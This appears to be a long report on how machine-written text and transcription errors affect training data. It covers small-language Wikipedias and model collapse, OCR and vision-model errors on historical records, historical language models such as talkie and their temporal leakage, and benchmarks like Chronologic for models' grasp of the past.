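OKA's founder replied with his own figures in *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026), a post on Diff, the Wikimedia movement's blog. A study of 119 articles in ten language pairs found that translators had changed 27 per cent of the machine's text before publication. About a quarter of the corrections fixed faults already in the original article. Between 5 and 6 per cent of the errors altered the meaning.

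That last figure is a share of errors, so it can't be used to work out how many articles contained a change of meaning. It is also based on corrections, so it leaves out any errors the translator overlooked. The founder adds that editors had flagged well under 1 per cent of OKA's 10,000 articles for serious problems such as fabricated citations, but that figure too includes only problems that somebody noticed. The study covered 1,068 hours of work, or about nine hours an article. A job advertisement quoted by 404 Media called for 5 to 20 articles from a week of up to 40 hours, which leaves two to eight hours for each. OKA says that it sets no quotas and pays by the hour, but its ordinary translations may have received less checking than the ones in the study.

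Lebleu's checks depended on someone having time to open a book at the right page. According to Diff's *Small wikis in the age of AI* (2026), Gujarati Wikipedia had about 30,800 articles in May 2026, three administrators, and 84 editors active in the previous month, or about 370 articles per active editor. The post, written by someone who builds tools for communities that write in Indian languages, argues that a wiki's smallness should be judged by the number of people available to notice a bad edit. The Cebuano edition, in a language of the Philippines, has more than six million articles, but a single program created almost all of them.

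The same post describes a use of machine translation that seems to have worked. Wikipedia's Content Translation tool prepares a draft for an editor to correct. In three years, the number of articles made with it in Indian-language editions grew from under 11,000 to 59,641. Editors delete these articles less often than ones written from scratch. Deletion is a poor test of quality where few people check articles, although the same shortage of checkers affects articles written from scratch in those editions.

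The National Library of Wales' *Developing responsible approaches to AI-generated content in the Welsh language* describes a project that reduces how much a model has to supply. Birthplaces, dates and education come from Wikidata, a multilingual database, along with their references, and people remain accountable for the content. When someone corrects a Wikidata entry, lists such as filmographies change to match. This approach suits biographies built from standard facts better than explanations of events, such as why a strike failed.

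### Whether small communities lose most

In *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) argue that model collapse will reach communities with little text or money first and harm them most. Much of these communities' writing is already in the tail of the training data, which repeated training on model output removes. They also expect machine-written text to make up a larger share of writing in languages with poorer speakers. Human writing online depends on resources such as access and education, but chatbots make text easy for anyone to produce, so the amount of machine-written text should follow population more closely.

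Collecting more human text would help, but these communities are the least able to do it. Jarvis and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the regression model of Dohmatob and colleagues, in which cutting the error to a tenth takes ten times as many examples if the data is clean, but a hundred times as many if a tenth of it is synthetic. Filtering out machine-written text could also do harm, because an automatic filter may discard genuine but unusual language. Jarvis and colleagues also describe an uncomfortable choice for a community, which might publish machine-written text in its own language just to stay represented in multilingual models, but would contaminate the little data it has by doing so.

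The theory of repeated training supports part of this. Schaeffer and colleagues based their reassuring estimate of the time to total collapse on a corpus the size of the whole web, and Jarvis and colleagues rightly object that many languages have far less text. But corpus size hardly affects the chance that an account existing in a single copy will be lost under replacement. Small communities would lose a greater share of their history this way only if more of it rests on single documents, which seems likely but is not measured in the paper.

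The paper's one experiment is weak support for its argument. The researchers used GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, to calculate the perplexity of sentences in several languages that share the Latin alphabet, then added sentences generated by the model. Perplexity fell in every language and the distributions began to overlap, which fits the idea that machine-written text is more uniform. But Swedish and Polish shifted most, although both have far more text online than Albanian, one of the paper's examples of a language in the tail. OpenAI also trained GPT-2 almost entirely on English, so its perplexity is a poor guide to how much text a language has. The researchers call the result preliminary.

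They also consider that they may be wrong about the cause. Models may stabilise with enough human text, and the apparent effects of collapse could come from the widening gap in resources. Users also normally tell a model which language to write in, so a multilingual model does not drift from Albanian into English as an unprompted one might.

The Greenlandic case fits the broad claim that small communities are vulnerable. Translation software produced bad text, and there were too few people to remove it. But the case does not demonstrate the mechanism, because nobody trained a series of models on that text and measured what they lost.

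*The AI Democratization Paradox* (Zhu and Walker, 2026) provides a better test of who benefits, using evidence from before chatbots. Wikipedia added Google Translate to its translation tool in January 2019, and the rollout reached languages at different times, so the study could compare editions that had the new system with ones that did not yet. The number of articles created by translation rose by 139 per cent, with no drop in quality or readership. But the largest editions gained three to four times as much as mid-sized ones and more than ten times as much as the smallest. The share of translations made from English rose from 68 to 81 per cent.

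These results suggest that a small edition is more likely to miss the benefits of translation than to be overwhelmed by translations. The growing dependence on English is closer to what Jarvis and colleagues fear, since translating articles from English also imports the English edition's choice of subjects. But editors can counter this, as they did when they translated biographies of women at twice the rate that Zhu and Walker would have expected from the existing articles. Whether chatbots have changed this pattern since 2022 is a separate question.

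So far, there is little evidence that machine-written text makes up a larger share of writing in poorer languages, as the argument predicts it will. Visokay and colleagues estimate a lower share for pages without English than for English-only pages. This comparison is not decisive, because their detector is weak outside English and the pages without English include French and Japanese as well as Greenlandic.

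The cases support a narrower conclusion than the paper's: communities with few editors are the least able to notice and remove false text. Many small Wikipedias are also the only reference work in their language. It is plausible but untested that these communities will lose the most through repeated training. Closing a Wikipedia does not destroy the surviving documents in its language, but those documents may be the only trustworthy text from which a future model could learn it. The model's grasp of the language would then depend heavily on how accurately people transcribe them.

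### Copies that read too well

Conventional OCR software makes mistakes that are easy to see. In one machine transcription of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, Dorothy is "getting near the Emerald Cit4", and whole phrases come out as punctuation. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) reproduce the passage in *Introducing talkie* to explain a difficulty they had in training talkie, a language model that learned only from text published before 1931.

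Researchers measured the effect of transcription errors by training models on different transcriptions of the same old texts. With a given amount of computing, a model trained on conventional OCR reached only 30 per cent of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions, averaged over 63 tests. Removing typical OCR errors with simple rules raised this to about 70 per cent. So more than half of the loss came from errors that simple rules could fix, and the rest presumably came from words that the software had left out or damaged too badly. If a document survives only as a poor transcript, a model may learn very little from it even when it is in the corpus.

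Vision-language models make fewer mistakes, but Levine and colleagues found that they tend to insert modern facts into the old texts. These models generate each token based on both the image and the words they have already written. Sharp print is enough to determine the token, but when the print is faint, the model relies more on what usually comes next in its training text, most of which is modern. Its mistakes therefore tend to replace unusual text with more predictable text, and they leave no garbled text for a cleaning rule to detect.

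If such a model transcribed the strike report of 1874 and filled a damaged line with a fact from 1900, a model trained on that transcript would learn that a journalist knew the fact in 1874. No one has traced most of the false material described above into a training corpus, but Levine and colleagues found these errors in text they were preparing for one. They did not report how many there were, and they are now developing their own OCR system for historical documents.

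Omissions are even harder to detect. Jesús Sanjurjo, a historian of slavery, has spent a year reading the nineteenth-century registers of Havana's royal prison with an AI model. The twelve volumes contain tens of thousands of handwritten pages and list thousands of prisoners, with their age, legal condition, alleged offence and fate. Many of these people appear in few other records. In *The Machine's Silences*, Sanjurjo (2026) finds that the model is quick and mostly accurate. It typically errs by leaving things out, such as a note in the margin, a second offence or the short line recording that a prisoner died. Sanjurjo also mentions that models silently modernise period spelling.

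A reader can catch a detail that the machine invented by checking it against the original page. A missing line is harder to catch because the transcript contains nothing to check. The reader has to confirm that everything on the page appears in the transcript, which is most of the work the machine was supposed to save.

The project expects errors. It has each page read twice, with neither reading based on the other, and records how certain each item is instead of giving the whole entry one score. It separates what is on the page from what someone inferred, and documents corrections without overwriting the earlier version. If each reading missed one marginal note in 20, and the misses were independent, both would miss only one in 400. Two readings by the same model are unlikely to be that independent, because a note too faint for the first will often be too faint for the second. The historians,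 including colleagues in Havana who know the books, still make the decisions that change what a record means.

Sanjurjo gives no error rate, and says that the models' biases on Hispanic colonial records remain largely unmeasured. The usual measure would not capture the problem well in any case. Researchers normally score a transcript by its character error rate,

character error rate = (S + D + I) / N,

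where S, D and I are the numbers of characters that the software substituted, deleted and inserted, and N is the number of characters on the page. Suppose that a register page has 2,000 characters and the model leaves out a 28-character line stating that a prisoner died of fever. The error rate is 1.4 per cent. A conventional transcript with 100 wrong characters scattered across the page scores 5 per cent, but a reader could probably still make out that the prisoner had died. A wrong digit in a date adds only 0.05 per cent.

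A more useful test would count factual errors. Someone would transcribe a random sample of entries without seeing the machine's version, then record how often the machine had changed or omitted a name, a date or a death. This takes a lot of checking when errors are rare. Even if 300 sampled entries contained no omitted deaths, the true rate could be as high as about 1 per cent, by the statistical rule of dividing three by the sample size. In a register of 10,000 entries, that would mean up to about 100 missing deaths.

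Models can also write misleading accounts from correct transcripts. When the Havana team asked models to write prisoners' biographies from the registers, the biographies kept telling a story of adversity, striving and redemption, whatever the prompt. But the registers mostly record reoffending, transfers, fever and release, without comment.

The project's database records where every value came from, including which model produced it, when, and whether a person has verified it. A training corpus usually keeps little more than the text. Without those labels in a transcript, a model learns from a clerk's words and a machine's guess in the same way.

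## Models trained only on dated human text

Developers who no longer trusted recent text could fall back on documents written before language models existed. Several groups have tried an extreme version of this by building historical language models, also called vintage or history models, which are trained only on text from before a chosen date. Economists and historians want a model without hindsight, and computer scientists want to test models on problems whose solutions cannot be in the training text. These aims mattered more to the groups than avoiding model collapse, but the results also show how much a system can learn from old documents alone.

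An ordinary model told to write as if it were 1905 fails to keep even to the spelling of the period, though this approach would be much cheaper than training a new model. Polish printers before 1918 often wrote *-cya* in words that now have *-cja*. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, gave two modern Polish models four passages from old newspapers in the older spelling and had them write more text. One model still used the modern form 45 per cent of the time, and the other 77 per cent. A model that Kocur had trained only on Polish text from 1800 to 1918 used it 3 per cent of the time.

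### Sources and scale

| Model | Parameters | Training corpus | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | Up to 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1700–1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Several cutoffs, 1913–1946 |
| TimeCapsule | 1.2 billion | 16 billion words | 1800–1875 |
| Wieszcz-XIX (largest of three) | 349 million | 6.7 billion tokens | 1800–1918 |

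Levine and colleagues trained talkie on English-language books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because American copyright has expired on works published by then. Luo and colleagues took 98 per cent of TypewriterLM's corpus from Harvard Library's books and added small collections such as parliamentary debates and trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court.

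Göttlich and colleagues gave the Ranke-4B models different cutoffs, so a researcher can ask the same question of a model whose training text ends before the First World War and one whose text ends after the Second. They report that these models reproduce the beliefs of a period more reliably, but their essay gives no scores. Kocur's Polish corpus is mostly periodical issues. *TIMECAPSULE* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026) describes TimeCapsule, a model trained on mainly British publications, over a third of them parliamentary or legal.

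Hobbyists can now afford to make small models of this kind. Kocur trained three for about $104 in rented computing, and *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) describes one with a cutoff of 1900 that cost about $80.

The supply of historical text limits how large these models can be. The corpus used to train talkie is less than 2 per cent of the size of FineWeb, the filtered web collection. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, which they think would be enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. In April 2026 they were training a model comparable to GPT-3 and hoped to release it that summer.

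A common rule of thumb is to use about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. talkie's corpus has exactly that ratio. At that ratio, a trillion tokens would be enough for a model with about 50 billion parameters. TypewriterLM has only 7.5 tokens per parameter, so its developers trained it on the corpus about 2.6 times over. Repeating the text helps, but less than using a larger model. A second pass through the Polish corpus cut perplexity by 9 to 11 per cent, while a model two or three times as large cut it by 18 to 21 per cent.

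The supply of dated text is much more limited in Polish than in English. The Internet Archive lists about 358,000 Polish items from 1800 to 1918, and Kocur had already collected 295,000 of them. The Polish National Library holds the best press collection from the period. Kocur could not access the transcripts on its website while building the corpus in the summer of 2026, but by November anyone could download them.

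### How later facts get in

Temporal leakage occurs when text or knowledge from after a historical language model's training cutoff gets into the model. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, a version of talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed three New Deal laws. Roosevelt first won the presidency in 1932, so no document from 1930 or earlier could have supplied that answer. The model dated two of the laws, the Agricultural Adjustment Act and the Emergency Banking Act, to 1935 instead of 1933, so it had probably picked up fragments rather than a full account.

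Levine and colleagues attribute the answer to imperfect filtering but do not identify the documents responsible. A leak of this kind can happen in four steps:

1. A library gives a document too early a date. This may be a simple mistake, or the date may be right for most of the text but not all of it. The Decoder's article on talkie gives the example of a 1925 book with a preface from a 1960 edition. Editors also add footnotes and introductions.
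2. The developer selects documents by catalogue date, and the later pages enter the corpus with the old ones.
3. A filter fails to catch them. talkie's filter looked for anachronistic runs of words but judged each document as a whole. A few pages about Roosevelt may make little difference to the score of a long book.
4. The model trains on the leaked pages. It is more likely to retain a major subject such as the New Deal, because many of them mention it.

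Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to misdated volumes of journals or other series. The catalogue's main date for a series may be the year it began, so a volume from the 1960s could pass as a document from before 1913.

Kocur's audit of the Polish corpus shows how much work a reliable cutoff takes. A search for "Hitler" found 331 documents supposedly from before 1919. But many words that seem modern were false alarms. "Telefon" appeared in 72,719 documents, and Stalin was a surname in the press of 1914. Late dates were also misleading. OCR had turned 1289 into 1989 in an encyclopaedia, and a loan made in 1908 ran until 1968.

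Kocur removed any document with strong evidence of modern origin, such as the word "Gestapo" or a modern publisher's copyright line. Weaker evidence, such as the Polish word for computer or a late year, counted only if enough of the spelling was also modern. A separate check of the files' sources found 13 scans from a collection of modern books, none of which the catalogue's date field had flagged. In total, Kocur removed 3,733 of 298,102 files, including 418 duplicates.

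Some later text still got into the corpus. Wolne Lektury, an online library of literature, classifies a translation by the period of the original work, so translations of Proust from the late 1930s were included. After training the models, Kocur found 90 documents from this library that were certainly too late, making up 0.04 per cent of the corpus. Counting every doubtful case from the library would raise the share to 0.38 per cent, or about 26 million tokens.

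### Testing the cutoff

One way to test a cutoff is to measure how improbable a model finds a description of an event:

bits per byte = −log₂ p(description) / length in bytes.

Like perplexity, this measure is higher when the model predicts a text badly, but it allows a fair comparison between models that split text into different tokens. Levine and colleagues calculated it for nearly 5,000 events from a *New York Times* feature. talkie's score rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise around the cutoffs of other historical models, but none in a modern Llama model.

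Kocur ran the test on individual words. The largest Polish model scored 3.9 bits per byte on words from after 1918 and 0.9 on words from the period. With this gap, a ten-byte modern word is more than a billion times less probable than a period word of the same length. Two modern Polish models had almost no gap. Kocur had used some of the test words to remove documents, which could have exaggerated the result, but 14 other words, including those for penicillin and helicopter, gave almost the same gap.

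When Kocur's model had to complete a sentence about an event after its cutoff, it usually substituted something earlier. It dated the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince. It had Poland joining the European Union in 1669, apparently treating it as a union of dynasties. A user who did not know the right answers could easily mistake these for facts.

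Average scores can hide individual leaks, so Luo and colleagues also asked historical models about 1,744 events from 1700 to 2025. To count as strictly correct, an answer had to give the right year and some information not in the question. A looser standard ignored the year.

| Model after tuning | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, loose | After cutoff, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.9% |
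| TypewriterLM | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 (3.3 billion parameters) | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsule | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

These were well-known events from Wikipedia's timelines, and Luo and colleagues kept only the ones that a current Gemini model could correctly answer questions about. talkie still failed the strict test on about two thirds of the events before its cutoff.

The low leakage scores are weak evidence of a clean corpus, because a model that retains little of its training text will also retain little of what leaks in. TypewriterLM gave a loosely correct answer for 20.3 per cent of events before its cutoff and 0.6 per cent of events after it. If it recalled leaked events at the same rate as legitimate ones, its corpus would cover about 3 per cent of the later events. The real share could be higher, because a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents than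 an earlier one. Leakage may also raise a model's score for the period before its cutoff, since a modern account of the 1870s could supply a correct answer about that decade.

One ignorant answer does not prove that no later information leaked into a model's training data. According to The Decoder, talkie's output described a second world war as unlikely on the grounds that the madness of 1914–1918 had passed. But Levine and colleagues found that the same model had some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

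### The same model trained on the web

To find out what talkie loses by learning only from old text, Levine and colleagues trained a second model on FineWeb, using the same architecture and amount of computation. The two models did about equally well on core tests of language understanding and numeracy, but talkie did worse on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

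The researchers suspect that poor OCR and a different mix of subjects explain the rest. Poor OCR is a plausible cause because models learned much worse from conventional transcripts in the team's other experiments. If it is the main cause, better transcription could recover much of the missing knowledge without newer text.

Historical models also score lower on modern tests because the prose is unfamiliar to them. HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test in which a model picks the most sensible way to continue a description of an everyday situation. Luo and colleagues selected 5,362 questions on fairly timeless activities such as cooking and fishing, then had Claude rewrite some of them in the style of around 1800, leaving 2,048. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36 to 40 per cent, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66 to 54 per cent, which narrowed the gap from 30 points to 14.

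talkie can also do a little that its corpus could not have taught it directly. Given a few examples of Python programs, it solved some simple programming problems. In one, it turned a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus. It remained far behind the model trained on the web, which contains code.

These comparisons suggest that a model can learn general language skills from old text about as well as from the web. They do not measure the harm from machine-written text, because the two corpora differ in period, subject and transcription quality.

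### Modern AI in the tuning

A newly trained model only continues text. To make it answer questions, developers tune it on examples of good answers, which modern people or current language models usually write. So even if every document in the original corpus is correctly dated, the resulting chatbot may not be purely historical.

Levine and colleagues first turned period etiquette manuals, cookbooks, letter-writing guides and encyclopaedias into pairs of requests and answers. They then had talkie respond to newly generated requests and trained it towards the kind of response that Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged better. Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this makes its behaviour anachronistic, and an earlier version wrote in listicles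 after the process.

In Luo and colleagues' test, talkie's strict score for events before its cutoff rose from 2.9 per cent without tuning to 34.5 per cent with it. Most of the improvement probably came from learning to answer questions instead of continuing them. But Claude may also have passed on some facts about the years before 1931, and a test of later events could not detect that.

*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes a precaution in which a current OpenAI model checks every tuning example and rejects any that mention real events, real people or specific dates. Most examples pass, because they deal with formatting, mathematics or code. Luo and colleagues argue that removing facts is not enough, since modern habits of language remain.

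They tried to solve this by restricting the vocabulary of TypewriterLM's training answers. Each answer y comes from a passage p in a document from before 1913. A program accepts it only if every word belongs to

V(p) ∪ A,

where V(p) is the set of words in the passage and A is a short list of grammatical words such as "the" and "thou". Any number must also appear in the passage. If the passage were the mill strike report of 1874, an answer could not use the phrase "industrial action" unless the journalist had used both words.

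The program checks only vocabulary, so it would pass both "The owners refused the strikers" and "The strikers refused the owners", which use the same words but differ in meaning. Modern AI was also involved. Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 answers, which people then reviewed. Luo and colleagues used these examples to train their own model to write questions for many more answers. Another language model removed the poor results, leaving 287,860 question-and-answer pairs.

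Despite the restriction, the two tuned versions of TypewriterLM won 42 and 46.5 per cent of the time in one comparison of answers against GPT-1900, whose developer had tuned it on unrestricted answers from modern models. But TypewriterLM has more than twice as many parameters, so the restriction may have lowered the quality of its answers more than these win rates show.

### The Time Machine Experiments

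Historical models can change what people believe about the past. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether talking to talkie would weaken the common belief that people used to be more moral. The study randomly assigned 240 adults in the United States and Britain to talk to either talkie (121 people) or OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (119 people).

After a short conversation, each participant predicted how the model would judge four situations adapted from old opinion polls, and what reason it would give. One was about a married woman taking a paid job when her husband could already support the household. Participants had up to three attempts at each and received feedback. Before and after the session, they rated from 1 to 7 how much people today value being kind, honest, nice and good, and how much people did about 100 years ago.

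| Group | Past, before session | Past, after session | Today minus past, before | Today minus past, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 5.49 | 4.66 | −0.80 | +0.07 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.54 | 5.39 | −0.61 | −0.54 |

A negative number in the last two columns means that participants thought morality had declined. After talking to talkie, participants on average no longer thought so, and the change was 0.79 points larger than in the GPT-5.5 group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.44 to 1.15). Their ratings of people today hardly changed, so they had come to think worse of the past. They were also more likely than the GPT-5.5 group to report that the conversation had changed how they saw the past, but not more likely to report that it had made them reconsider their own values.

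The cause is less certain. Participants knew that talkie was a historical model, and it also differs from GPT-5.5 in size, style and ability. Using talkie's web-trained counterpart as the control would have removed some of these differences. Many participants chose to ask talkie about women's rights, race and homosexuality, the subjects on which they could expect its answers to be most objectionable to them. The second rating came only minutes after the conversation, so the effect may not last.

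The study also can't show that participants' beliefs became more accurate. Yakura and colleagues describe talkie as an extension of what people wrote and libraries preserved, not a sample of public opinion in 1930. A twenty-minute session with a model that misrepresented the period could presumably have changed people's minds just as easily.

Imitations of old writing could also cause problems for archives. Grigorian and Yaghoobian showed excerpts to two humanities scholars, who each mistook about 40 per cent of the genuine Victorian ones for machine-written text. Two readers are far too few for a reliable rate, but the result suggests that style alone may not be enough to identify a real document.

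### What old text leaves out

Dated text has large gaps even when every date is right. Masculine pronouns outnumber feminine ones by five to one in TimeCapsule's corpus. In *The Archive is Not a Toy*, Polay, Farr and Jack (2026) complain that talkie's sources seem to include only printed text in English. They point out that most digitised handwriting has no transcript for a model to learn from. Historians have learned about enslaved people from colonial ledgers and about Indigenous communities from oral tradition, but a model cannot learn from sources that are missing from its training data.

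Five months before talkie's release, Farr asked two of its developers how they would choose texts and acknowledge gaps. According to the article, they considered this outside the project's scope at the time. Levine and colleagues do call adding other languages a high priority, partly to include more perspectives.

Relying on a few large collections makes the gaps worse. Harvard supplied nearly all of TypewriterLM's text, and one library in Kraków supplied almost four fifths of the Polish corpus, so both models reflect the tastes of particular librarians. Processing also removed text. Kocur's program deleted lines in which too few words consisted of letters, which took out 12 per cent of the text but 52 per cent of the digits. The deleted lines included many tables, price lists and dated entries, which an economic historian would miss most. Of 20 short passages sampled from the remaining text,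 nine were too jumbled for Kocur to reconstruct.

Historical models also reproduce the prejudices of their sources. Polay and colleagues object that talkie gave racist and sexist answers without explaining that they reflected a narrow part of society. Grigorian and Yaghoobian argue that removing such material would falsify the record and make a model useless for studying racism and empire. Treating researchers and the public differently can help reconcile these positions. Kocur released the Polish models to researchers unaltered, with documentation, but advises against offering them to the public without a filter and a clear explanation.

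A cutoff also removes later knowledge about earlier times. Scholars deciphered Linear B, a script of Bronze Age Greece, in 1952, so no model with a cutoff of 1930 could learn what is written on the tablets. A corpus that selects by publication date may also lack genuine old documents. It would leave out a striker's letters from 1874, for example, if an archive first published them in 1950.

Someone who only wanted to avoid machine-written text could use a much later cutoff. A corpus ending in 2022 could include everything in these models' corpora plus nine more decades of books, journalism and scholarship, although copyright restricts much of that. talkie's performance is therefore closer to a minimum for what trusted human text can support than to an estimate of its full potential, but it already shows that a fluent model does not need recent web text.

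It is still unclear whether such a model can preserve rare facts, because these tests used well-known events, none as obscure as the mill strike. talkie was trained on newspapers, so its corpus might contain the report, but the developers had not released that corpus when Polay and colleagues wrote in July 2026. If talkie failed a question about the strike, an outsider could not tell whether the report was missing from the corpus or the model had not retained it.

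## How well current models represent the past

In the clearest comparison so far, a test of English writing from 1831 to 1930, the models of 2026 did much better than those of 2024. They should have done worse if machine-written text were already making models worse at history.

### Results from 2024 and 2025

Early results were poor. Hauser, Kondor and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models' Expert-Level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, tested seven models with a databank that records features of 600 past societies, from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution. Each question asks whether a characteristic was present, inferred present, inferred absent or absent in a given society and period, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* page, so the model must also judge how direct the evidence is. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, reached a balanced accuracy of 46 per cent,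 against 25 per cent for guessing. Balanced accuracy gives each of the four answers equal weight, so a model cannot raise its score by always choosing the most common one. The more advanced models did worst on Oceania and Sub-Saharan Africa.

*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) tested how well models imitate period prose, rather than what they know about the past. The researchers gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 and told it to continue in the same style. A program trained to date prose most often placed the results in the twenty-first century, even when GPT-4o had seen 20 examples. Fine-tuning a smaller model on period text largely corrected the apparent date. Expert readers who were shown one authentic passage and three machine-written ones still chose the authentic passage as the original 56 per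 cent of the time, the fine-tuned model's 30 per cent and GPT-4o's 10 per cent. The researchers tentatively concluded that a reliable simulation might need a model trained on period prose from the start.

### How Chronologic works

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, September 2026) describes a larger test that all three researchers also worked on. The test has 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts, including diaries, trial records, textbooks and novels. The team avoided famous authors and searched for books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and English books published in cities such as Bombay and Tokyo. To check whether models had memorised the texts, the team removed 60 obscure names from passages in 16 of the books and asked four models to fill in the blanks. The models got none right in 240 attempts.

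The model must fill a gap in a passage in 359 of the questions and write a new passage or line of dialogue in 273. Another 234 test knowledge and inference, and a person of the time could not have answered some of these. For example, a model answering from a 1924 radio textbook should decline to explain the advantages of an antenna invented in the 1940s.

Every question includes a description of the context that the answer should fit. One is about how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, and the answer should resemble one by Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist writing in 1922. Basu stressed that Indians had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote his minute on education. One of the wrong answers comes from an 1882 colonial government report that gave Macaulay the credit. This was a genuine view from the period, but the answer is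 wrong because Basu did not hold it.

Underwood and colleagues scored the models in two ways. One was likelihood scoring, in which they calculated the probability a model assigns to the authentic answer and to each of three to seven wrong ones. This method requires the model's internal probabilities, so they used it only for models with downloadable weights.

In free generation, the model writes its own answer. For 520 of the simpler questions, a Claude model compares this answer with the authentic one without knowing which is which, and the answer passes if it is at least as good. The other 346 questions, including all those that call for new writing, allow partial credit. A Claude model compares the answer with each authentic and wrong answer in turn, and a formula also used to rate chess players converts the wins and losses into a strength θ:

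P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(θ_B − θ_A)).

The final score depends on the gap Δ between the strength of the model's answer and the average strength of the authentic ones:

score = σ(a + b·Δ),

where σ again squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The researchers fixed a so that an answer as strong as the average authentic one scores 0.9, or 90 out of 100.

One question is about an American military engineer who in 1861 considered whether rifled guns would replace the new 15-inch smooth-bore ones. GPT-4o predicted that both types would coexist until rifled technology matured. Its answer beat two genuine passages from the wrong settings but lost to answers by newer Claude and Gemini models, and it scored only 16. It probably lost because it was worded too confidently about the historical outcome.

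Two more programs measure style. One estimates when a text was written, and a model scores 100 for date fidelity if the program's errors on the model's text resemble its errors on genuine passages of the same date and length. The other estimates whether a passage is authentic period prose or a machine imitation.

### What the newer models can do

These are the main results for free generation, with all scores out of 100:

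| Model | Filling gaps | New writing | Knowledge and inference | Date fidelity | Human authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, tuned | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 | 32.1 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 | 11.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 | 94.2 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.4, wrong contexts | 83.7 | 54.3 | 85.9 | 91.0 | 26.9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 28.7 |
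| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 | 23.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.8 | 60.9 | 98.2 | 76.7 | 27.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 66.6 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 24.0 |

The score for new writing rose from 26.0 for GPT-4o in summer 2024 to 44.0 for GPT-4.1 in spring 2025 and 71.7 for GPT-5.6 in summer 2026. Six human readers compared pairs of answers to check the scores. The chance that a reader prefers the higher-scoring model's answer starts at 50 per cent and rises by about five percentage points for every ten-point difference in score. At that rate, a reader would prefer GPT-5.6's answer to GPT-4o's about 73 per cent of the time.

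Models have improved even more at writing in the style of a given period. In 2025, keeping prose from sounding modern seemed to require fine-tuning or training on period text, but GPT-6 Astra now does this from a prompt.

All the models still write in a shared, recognisably machine-made style. Even talkie, which learned from old text, scored only 32.1 for human authenticity. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on period prose raised its authenticity score from 11.9 to 88.4, but its score for filling gaps fell from 65.6 to 38.9. Because fine-tuning can raise the authenticity score so easily, Underwood and colleagues advise giving that score little weight. They describe the remaining faults as caricature. Characters in novels say "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and women become exaggeratedly pious. The models can often detect such faults. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering,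 chose the authentic text over their own low-scoring answer 71 to 84 per cent of the time.

For the "wrong contexts" row, the researchers shuffled the descriptions of context, so a question about Basu's history might come with the description of a different book. GPT-5.4's score for new writing fell by 13.7 points, and its other two main scores fell by 6 to 7 points. The drop is good evidence that the model uses the description. But even with the wrong context, it scored 54.3 for new writing, higher than GPT-4.1 with the right one. Much of the score must therefore come from more general abilities, such as following instructions or writing plausible old prose, rather than from a grasp of how one group of people differed from another.

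Likelihood scoring produces a different ranking:

| Model before tuning | Filling gaps | New writing | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% |
| talkie's web-trained counterpart | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | 10.8% | 8.8% | 38.0% |

The figures show the share of questions on which the model gave the authentic answer the highest probability. talkie led in every group, although Qwen has more than five times as many parameters. Some of this lead comes from style, because modern models assign higher probability to modern phrasing, and on longer answers they can score below chance. Style should matter less for the short answers to knowledge questions, where talkie still beat its web-trained counterpart by ten points, even though the counterpart had been ahead on general knowledge tests.

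Underwood and colleagues warn against choosing a winner. A good likelihood score would mean that a model reflects how probable a statement was in its period. Researchers could use such a model to study, for example, how manners changed, but they consider no model good enough for that yet. A good score in free generation means only that the model can produce at least one suitable answer, perhaps after long reasoning.

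### What the rising scores can and cannot rule out

While these models were being developed, machine-written pages grew from a small share of the web to roughly a quarter, yet the scores rose steeply. The growth has therefore not caused a general decline in what models learn about the past, at least as measured by this test.

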